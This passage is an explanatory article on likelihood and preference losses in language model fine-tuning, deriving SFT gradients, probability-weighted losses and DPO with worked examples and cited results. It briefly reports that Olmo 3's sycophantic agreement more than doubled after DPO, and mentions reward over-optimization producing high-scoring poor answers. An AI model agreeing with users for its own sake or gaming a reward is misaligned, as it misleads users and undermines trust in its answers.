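# Likelihood and Preference Losses in Language Model Fine-Tuning

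## Language models, demonstrations and preference pairs

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, notes that a base model continues a user's text rather than answering it. An answer is only one of many things that can follow a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

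Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, which are prompts with example answers, and trains the model to raise the probability of each example answer, token by token. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers. The answer marked as better is called the preferred response, and the other is called the rejected response.

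Both kinds of training minimize a loss. SFT uses a likelihood loss, the negative log-probability of the example answer. A preference loss falls when the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected response's. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common choice, computes these scores from the language model's own probabilities, which the likelihood loss also uses.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

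Language models read and write text in tokens. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. At each step, the network condenses all the tokens so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. A matrix then converts the hidden embedding into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis of preference training on this two-part structure.

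Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(logit i) / [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … ]

Suppose that only three tokens can begin the answer to Lambert's question: "Paris" with a logit of 2, "The" with a logit of 1 and "What" with a logit of 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. So "Paris" has a probability of 0.665, "The" has 0.245 and "What" has 0.090. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But since the probabilities must add up to one, raising one token's logit alone lowers the probabilities of the others. For example, raising the logit of "The" from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of "Paris" to 0.468, even though the logit of "Paris"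 is still 2.

An answer usually has many tokens, and the model produces them one at a time, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Take an answer of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker that ends the response. Say the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.665, gives the full stop 0.8 once "Paris" is in place, and gives the end marker 0.9 after that. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.665 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.479. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

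log 0.665 + log 0.8 + log 0.9 = −0.408 − 0.223 − 0.105 = −0.736

which is the natural logarithm of 0.479. In general, for a prompt x and a response y, with π standing for the model,

log π(y | x) = log π(token 1 | x) + log π(token 2 | x, token 1) + …

One reason to use logarithms is that products of probabilities shrink quickly. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about seven in ten billion, but a manageable log-probability of about −21. For the same reason, long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones even when every token is likely, which matters when a loss compares two answers of different lengths.

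### One prompt, two kinds of data

A demonstration pairs a prompt, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", with an answer: "Sunlight contains many colours. Air scatters the blue part most, so blue light reaches your eyes from all over the sky." SFT trains the model to predict each token of the answer from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Developers normally exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions.

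The demonstration supplies a complete answer, word for word, but no bad answer and no information about which features of the good one mattered. "Sunlight is a mixture of colours" would have answered the child just as well, yet the loss treats it like any other departure from the example. Because softmax probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of "contains" at that position lowers the combined probability of the alternatives, including harmless ones.

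Suppose the same prompt also has a preference pair. The preferred response is the answer above, and the rejected response is: "Rayleigh scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength, so short wavelengths dominate diffuse sky radiation." Both are true. A human reader guesses at once that the reason for the label is the child's age, but the data contain only the label, not the reason. The answers also differ in length, in sentence structure, and in whether they address the reader as "you", and a model could learn from any of these differences. The label records only that one answer was preferred to the other, not by how much or whether the preferred answer is good.

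Unlike a demonstration, a preference pair includes an example of something to avoid. Lambert describes SFT as making per-token updates towards a specific response, and preference training as working on whole responses and on what makes one better than another. Pairs can also take less effort to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one.

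A preference pair provides little training signal about a trait that both answers share. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Value Drifts*, which tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration. SFT shifted the stances early and sometimes by a lot. With one demonstration dataset, the probability that a Llama model took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. DPO on a standard preference dataset then shifted stances on three topics by at most 0.13. The preferred and rejected responses in such datasets mostly took similar positions. When the researchers built pairs whose answers differed in their values, preference training could reshape the model's values too.

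### Where the two answers come from

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as preference pairs whose responses come from the model being trained or a recent saved copy of it. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model as a source of responses.) Off-policy data are responses from any other source, such as another model, a human writer or a public dataset.

The distinction is partly one of degree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Most of the answers its labelers compared came from OpenAI's models after SFT, and some came from models that had already had preference training. The answers therefore came from models close to the one being trained, but not always from its latest version.

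Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a clear off-policy case. Its preference data include 125,000 pairs in which the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected response from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The labels follow a rule of thumb that the larger model writes the better answer. But models of such different sizes differ in many ways, and the label does not distinguish among these differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with users for its own sake, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on these pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the part of the data that GPT-4.1 had judged.

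On-policy pairs cover answers the model tends to give, but they take more work to collect. A fully online method needs a person or a reward model to judge new answers throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise that takes less work, in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with existing off-policy pairs.

Whether on-policy data help enough to justify the extra effort seems to depend on the model and the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) used DPO throughout and varied only the source of the responses. Its results fit its hypothesis that on-policy data mostly help on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended writing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) ran two rounds of preference training on several models, with every ordering of on-policy and off-policy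 data. It explains the results by proposing that off-policy pairs work better in an early stage of alignment and on-policy pairs in a later one. By that account, Llama-3 was in the later stage from the start, while Phi-2 stayed in the early stage throughout. The difference between models is informative, but the paper assigns models to stages partly from the results that the stages are supposed to explain.

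### Reward models, reference models and KL divergence

A preference pair compares two answers, but some training methods need a score for a single answer, which a reward model provides. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from an SFT model. They removed the final layer, which produces logits, and trained the network to output one number for a prompt and an answer. Their labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

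Any such score reflects disagreements among the people whose judgments it is based on. Pairs of training labelers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model is also reliable only on text similar to its training data. A language model trained heavily to maximize the reward model's scores can start producing high-scoring but poorly written answers, which Lambert discusses as over-optimization.

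The usual safeguard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model, normally taken after SFT. Training then penalizes the language model for moving away from the copy. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the log of how much more probable each response has become:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

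The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. In the earlier three-token example, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and training raises the logit of "The" from 1 to 2, so that the new probabilities are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.117. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.106, so the order matters. Preference training uses the first of these, in which the weights are the trained model's probabilities, so the penalty is largest where that model often produces answers the reference model would rarely have produced.

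Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so developers sample a response and compute its log-ratio, which is the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If the other two tokens keep their probabilities, the probability of the answer "Paris." in the example falls from 0.479 to 0.337, and its log-ratio is −0.351. In the standard method, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers multiply this log-ratio by a constant called beta and subtract the result from the reward. A larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, since the model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

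DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference whenever they have it. When a public dataset comes from a model they don't have, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the model that generated the data. SimPO, which Bhatia and colleagues also tested, needs no reference model and uses only the current model's length-averaged log-probabilities.

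### The usual order of training

Developers usually run pretraining first, then SFT, then preference training. They sometimes finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two much shorter stages that finish the base model, then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for instance, whether code passes its tests. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days and everything after it about nine. SFT comes before preference training because comparisons between answers are of little use until the model can answer at all. This order has exceptions. The *Mellum2 Technical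 Report* (2026) describes models that go straight from SFT to reinforcement learning, with no reward model, since a program can check every training task. Ettinger and colleagues also release Olmo 3 variants that skip SFT and DPO. Lambert describes recent pipelines in which developers train several specialist models after a shared SFT stage, then distil them into a single student model that learns from all of them.

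### Three questions about the losses

Developers who use these losses, separately or in sequence, need to know how each one changes the probabilities of tokens, including those of the preferred response, and which loss produces the better model under what conditions. If the model is to serve speakers of many languages, they also need to know what data each loss requires. InstructGPT's training data were more than 96% English, and the model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages, so some behaviour carries over without examples in each one. Where it does not carry over to Swahili, for example, a demonstration requires a person or model able to write a good Swahili answer, while a preference pair requires two Swahili answers and a judge able to tell which is better.

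## The likelihood loss and its effect on token probabilities

Maximum likelihood is a general method of fitting a statistical model: choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In SFT the data are N demonstrations, each pairing a prompt x with an answer y. If the demonstrations are independent of one another, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of its answers. Taking the logarithm, flipping the sign and dividing by N gives a loss to minimize:

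L = −(1/N) × sum over demonstrations of log π(y | x)

Each answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so L consists of terms of the form −log p, where p is the model's probability for one demonstrated token. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.605, about 44 times as much.

### Covering every answer in the data

As the number of demonstrations grows, L approaches its expected value over the distribution that the answers come from. Call that distribution p_data. For a single prompt,

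expected loss = −sum over y of p_data(y | x) × log π(y | x) = H(p_data) + KL(p_data ‖ π)

Adding and subtracting log p_data inside the sum gives the second form. The entropy of the data, H(p_data), measures how much the answers vary and does not depend on the model. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is zero when the model gives every answer the same probability as the data distribution does.

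In SFT, the data distribution comes first in the KL divergence and supplies the weights, unlike in the KL penalty of preference training. The divergence is therefore large when the data contain an answer that the model would rarely produce. Suppose that nine out of ten annotators write that the capital of Australia is Canberra and one writes Sydney. The loss is lowest, at 0.325, for a model that answers "Sydney" a tenth of the time. A model that assigns probability 0.999 to Canberra and 0.001 to Sydney is almost always right, but its loss is 0.692. Its KL divergence is 0.37 in the order that SFT uses and only 0.10 in the other order. A model that assigned Sydney zero probability would have an infinite loss.

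This property is harmless, even desirable, when the data are clean and the model knows little. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) list the classical arguments for the loss. One is that it encourages calibrated probabilities, so that a model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.7. They point out that these arguments assume a simple classifier trained from scratch. In SFT, the model already has relevant knowledge, and a demonstration can contain thousands of tokens, some of them noise.

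### The gradient on the logits

At one position in an answer, let z_1, z_2, … be the logits and let y be the demonstrated token. Writing out the softmax gives

−log p_y = −z_y + log [ exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … ]

The derivative of the loss with respect to any logit z_i is the sum of the derivatives of its two terms. The first term's derivative is −1 if i is the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise. The second term's derivative is exp(z_i) divided by the total, which is p_i. The gradient is therefore p_i − 1 for the demonstrated token and p_i for every other token. As a vector, it is the predicted probabilities minus a one-hot target, which has a 1 for the demonstrated token and a 0 everywhere else.

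If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is the demonstrated one, the gradient of the loss with respect to their logits is 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. A step of size 1 subtracts these numbers from the logits, which lowers the first two and raises the third. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 0.303, 0.222 and 0.445. Dividing these by their total, 0.971, gives new probabilities of about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. The loss at this position falls from 1.61 to 0.78. A second step would raise the third token's probability only to 0.66, because the gradient on its logit has shrunk to −0.54.

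The step lowers the logit of the most probable competing token the most. The first token was 1.67 times as probable as the second before the step and 1.36 times as probable after it. Pushing down an unlikely token, as a preference loss can, tends to widen such gaps instead, which is called the squeezing effect. In a real network, the step changes weights that all positions share rather than the logits themselves, so training on one token also changes probabilities elsewhere.

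### Training on someone else's prefixes

During SFT, the tokens before each prediction come from the demonstration, even where the model would have produced different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training efficient because the full answer is already known, so the network can compute the loss at every position in parallel.

During generation, each new token follows the model's own earlier tokens rather than those of a demonstration. Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each token of writing something unlike anything in the demonstrations. Over 200 tokens, the chance of this happening at least once is 87%. Every later token then follows a prefix that SFT did not cover, and because competent writers make few mistakes, the demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from them. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is probably milder for a large language model than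 the arithmetic suggests, because pretraining covers a far wider range of text, including text with errors. But changing the weights of individual tokens does not remove it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the prefixes still come from the demonstrations even when the loss at each position takes a form borrowed from reinforcement learning.

### No ranking of wrong answers

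Suppose a demonstration reads "Take two tablets a day", and the model gives "two" a probability of 0.8 at the relevant position. The loss there is −log 0.8, or 0.223, whether the remaining 0.2 is on "2" or on "twenty". The gradient pushes each alternative down in proportion to its probability, regardless of its meaning.

The loss also does not depend on the quality of the demonstrated token. SFT applies its strongest correction when that token has a low probability, which Li, He and colleagues say can happen in two situations. The model may be uncertain, in which case it may learn something from the demonstration. Or it may assign a high probability to a sensible alternative, and the demonstration may be noisy or merely worded differently.

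### SFT as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward r(x, y) of the model's own answers by following the policy gradient, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

policy gradient = sum over y of π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

SFT moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y* | x), where y* is the demonstrated answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite this direction as a sum over all the answers the model could give:

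∇ log π(y* | x) = sum over y of π(y | x) × [ 1 if y = y*, otherwise 0 ] / π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Only the term for y* is nonzero, and in it the two factors of π cancel, so the two sides are equal. Comparing this with the policy gradient shows that SFT is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y* | x) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for any other answer, however good. The reward is 2.09 for the answer "Paris.", which has a probability of 0.479, and a million for a demonstration with a probability of one in a million.

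Wu and colleagues blame this reward for unstable training and poor generalization. The claim about instability needs qualification, because a model would sample the one-in-a-million answer only once in a million attempts, so the huge reward and the tiny probability cancel on average. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also points out that the gradient on the logits stays bounded. By the formula above, no entry can exceed 1 in size. Interpreting the loss this way does show that it emphasizes tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and developers can change that emphasis.

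### Weighting tokens by their probability

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability p for that token and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the weight cancels the division, and training raises p directly instead of log p. Li, Qiu and colleagues study the same objective as the loss −p, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) uses it alongside −log p in experiments on training with long reasoning traces. Both versions can be called "probability loss".

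In the three-token example, the probability loss scales the whole gradient by 0.2. One step then moves the probabilities to 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, so the demonstrated token gains 0.04 rather than the 0.26 it gains under log-likelihood. In general, a step raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − p under log-likelihood and p(1 − p) under the probability loss. These factors are 0.10 and 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, but 0.99 and 0.0099, a hundredfold difference, for a token with probability 0.01.

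Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public mathematics dataset, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. DFT beat SFT on all five models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. SFT lowered accuracy on some tests. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.7% before training, 2.5% after SFT and 8.6% after DFT. DFT also beat SFT at each of the four learning rates tested on the 1.5B model, so a badly tuned SFT baseline is a less likely explanation for the difference.

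Better demonstrations greatly improved plain SFT. Trained on OpenR1-Math, whose solutions come from the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, the 1.5B model reached 29.2% after SFT and 38.2% after DFT. Part of DFT's advantage on NuminaMath may therefore come from giving little weight to poor tokens in the data.

The derivation from reinforcement learning explains these gains less well than it first appears to, because it applies to whole answers and so implies weighting each answer by its total probability. When Wu and colleagues did this, the 1.5B model ended at 15.8%, slightly below its score before training, because the probabilities of whole answers are so small that almost no training signal remains. The version that works, DFT, weights each token separately. On the training tokens, SFT mostly raises the lowest probabilities, while DFT raises some probabilities and lets others fall. The tokens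 with the lowest probabilities after DFT are mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas.

Li, Qiu and colleagues place both losses in one family, (1 − p^α)/α. As α approaches 0 this becomes −log p, and at α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as −p. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has size p^α(1 − p), which peaks at a probability of 0.5 when α is 1 and at about 0.91 when α is 10. Raising α therefore shifts the training signal towards tokens the model already favours. In their mathematics experiments, a simpler change worked about as well, which was to keep −log p but skip every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.0% with this change, against 32.8% with the probability loss and 17.0% with ordinary SFT. So SFT's weakness in this setting comes mainly from the least likely tokens rather than the logarithm.

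Other methods use different signals to choose the weights:

- Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, goes the opposite way from DFT and weights a token by (1 − p)^γ, as *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) explains. The same paper's own method, TrimSFT, looks at the gap between the demonstrated token's logit and that of its strongest competitor, and gives most weight to tokens whose gap is near a chosen value.
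- Token-adaptive loss reweighting uses exp(log p / τ), which equals p^(1/τ), with a minimum so that no token drops out entirely. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula and sets τ afresh at each step from the current losses.
- Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, one of the baselines in *PriFT* (2026), keeps more of the loss where the model's predictions are spread out and reduces it where the model is confident. This comes closer to separating the uncertain model from the one that has a good alternative in mind.

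None of these weights is negative, so they can shrink an unwanted update but cannot reverse it. Li, He and colleagues therefore run ordinary SFT first, freeze the result, and then train small gates that can shrink, enlarge or reverse each part of the update. In mathematics, their method beat DFT by 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points on three Qwen models. The gates are trained only to make the model's predictions more certain, which helps if the model already favours the right token but, by the researchers' analysis, hurts if it favours a wrong one.

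### Softening the target

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, start from the distribution that a loss moves the model towards. If a distribution Q replaces the one-hot target, the gradient on logit i becomes p_i − Q_i. Subtracting any loss's logit gradient from the predicted probabilities therefore gives the target that the loss implies. In the three-token example, the probability loss has a gradient of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16, so its implied target is 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36, compared with 0, 0 and 1 for SFT. This target is a mixture, with a weight of 0.2 (the demonstrated token's probability) on the demonstrated token and 0.8 on the model's current predictions. When the demonstrated token's probability is close to zero, the target is almost identical to the model's current predictions, so the gradient is also close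 to zero.

Their method, Target-SFT, keeps the weight p on the demonstrated token but fills the rest of the target with a blend of the model's predictions and those of a teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It had the highest average score in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on NuminaMath, it reached 38.1%, against 32.9% for the probability loss and 16.7% for SFT. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher is a fairer comparison, since neither of those losses uses a teacher. It reached 30.8%, so it seems to matter how Target-SFT uses the teacher, not just that it has one.

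A reference model can also soften the target. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the SFT loss. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the model drifts under DFT alone, and adds a KL term with the base model as the first argument. As in the Canberra example, this order penalizes the model most when it stops giving answers that the base model gave. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter model with this combination, using a weight of 0.1 on the KL term.

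*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses a target that moves in stages from the current model towards a model that has already had SFT. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) adds a term to preserve the gaps among ten alternatives to the demonstrated token. Gaps of this kind narrowed in the worked example, where the ratio between the two competitors fell from 1.67 to 1.36.

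### Where plain log-likelihood still wins

The probability loss does best when the model's existing preferences are a good guide to the right answer. In other cases it often scores lower than −log p, sometimes much lower. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Training data and model | Before training | Log-likelihood | Probability loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (NuminaMath), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |
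| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |
| Mathematics (OpenR1), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | Xie and colleagues |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Seven low-resource languages, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |
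| Puzzles in text-art lettering, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | Li, Qiu and colleagues |

Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the base model's prior knowledge, which they estimate from the average probability it gives to the demonstration tokens before training. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medicine, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for the puzzles. At 0.01 the probability loss has almost no gradient, so it failed to raise the probability of the training answers, the quantity it is meant to maximize. A developer can run this check with little compute before choosing a loss, though the researchers warn that a model can be confident and wrong.

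Their experiment on general instructions found a similar pattern. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with each loss and had a judge compare the answers. The win rate of the probability loss, adjusted for answer length, rose from 41.0% at 3 billion parameters to 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. The researchers attribute the trend to model size, but they also cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 10⁻⁶ for the largest, which may have contributed.

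Knowledge alone cannot explain which loss works better, because of the results on OpenR1. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 39.0% with the probability loss and 19.7% with SFT, but on the larger and stronger 7B model the probability loss scored eight points lower than SFT. The medical results also differ between studies. On Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Qiu and colleagues measured a gap of about one point in favour of log-likelihood, while Xie and colleagues, using the same dataset and a learning rate two and a half times as high, measured a gap of nearly nine. Some of the apparent difference between losses may come from how sensitive each one is to the training set-up.

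Wrong training labels can also hurt accuracy much more with log-likelihood than with the probability loss. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, Li, Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0% with log-likelihood and 93.4% with the probability loss when the training labels were correct. After they corrupted a small share of the labels, the scores fell to 27.0% with log-likelihood and 91.6% with the probability loss. A larger fall with log-likelihood fits the theory, but the loss alone does not explain one this large. As in the Canberra and Sydney example, when only a few labels are wrong, the loss is still lowest for a model that usually gives the right answer, so something else in the training probably went wrong.

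The most relevant result for a model that must serve many languages comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on 95,000 examples in Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Log-likelihood gave the best scores in every language with both models. The scores are low, since guessing would earn about 10% on a test with up to ten options per question, but the choice of loss made a clear difference. In Telugu, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.0% to 13.3% with log-likelihood and fell to 2.5% with the probability loss.

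## From the Bradley-Terry model to direct preference optimization

SFT maximizes the probability of example answers. Preference data contain labels instead, which maximum likelihood can also fit if a statistical model assigns a probability to each possible label. Most preference losses use a model for ranking items from paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*.

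### A score for each answer

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that one answer beats another depends on their scores:

P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = exp r(x, y_1) / [ exp r(x, y_1) + exp r(x, y_2) ] = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is softmax with two options. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score lead of 1 gives a winning probability of 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. As with logits, adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to a prompt changes none of these probabilities.

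The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per answer determines the probabilities for every comparison, which rules out cycles. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give an example in which answer A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time. The three score differences would have to be 4.60, 1.10 and 1.10, but differences around a loop must add up to zero. Cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. If three raters rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. For reasons like this, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) write in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that assuming a single score per answer is not reasonable for data pooled across raters, although they use this assumption for most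 of their own analysis.

### The likelihood of a label

Suppose a dataset has N preference pairs, and let y_w and y_l stand for the preferred ("winning") and rejected ("losing") responses in each. If the labels are independent of one another, the steps that led to the SFT loss now give the usual loss for training a reward model:

L_R = −(1/N) × sum over pairs of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Like the SFT loss, this loss is an average of −log p, but p is now the probability that the model gives to a label with two possible values, rather than to one of a vast number of possible answers. A reward model that scores both responses equally gives each label a probability of one half, so its loss is log 2, or 0.693. If raters choose one response 80% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, which requires the response's score to be log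 4, or 1.386, higher than the other's. The expected loss is then 0.500, which is the entropy of the labels and the lowest any model can achieve.

A reward model's scores can be any real numbers, so raising one answer's score does not have to lower any other's. DPO replaces these scores with quantities computed from probabilities, which must add up to one.

### The best model for a given reward

In the two-stage method, developers first fit a reward model and then train the language model to maximize its scores, minus the KL penalty. For one prompt, the objective is

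J(π) = sum over y of π(y | x) × r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Rafailov and colleagues start from the distribution that maximizes J, which earlier researchers had already worked out. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

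To see that π* is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

This step requires a positive β and a reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability. It also assumes that the trained model can represent any distribution over answers, including π*. A real network has a fixed number of weights, so it may not be able to do this.

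Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to Z = 2.793. Dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, C's optimal probability would be more than 0.999.

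When β = 1, B's probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, even though B has a higher reward than A and would usually be preferred to it. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here. The objective itself is therefore consistent with some likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls while the preference loss improves.

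### Cancelling the normalizing constant

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 answers of 200 tokens alone. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [ π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

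In the example, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. None equals its answer's reward, but consecutive log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

The last step replaces π* with the language model being trained, π, and inserts the difference into the reward-model loss. For one pair,

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

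The two terms inside the sigmoid are implicit rewards, each equal to β times a log-ratio, and the difference between them is the margin. Training minimizes the average of this loss over the pairs. Computing the loss for each pair requires two log-probabilities from the trained model and two from the reference model, but no sampling.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref) can express any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same labels and have the same optimal model. Each group of such rewards contains exactly one of this form, because only one choice of the added amount makes π's probabilities sum to one. The normalizing constant also cancels when labelers rank several answers instead of comparing two, so the derivation extends to rankings.

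### The gradient and its weight

Let m be the margin. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(−m) × [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

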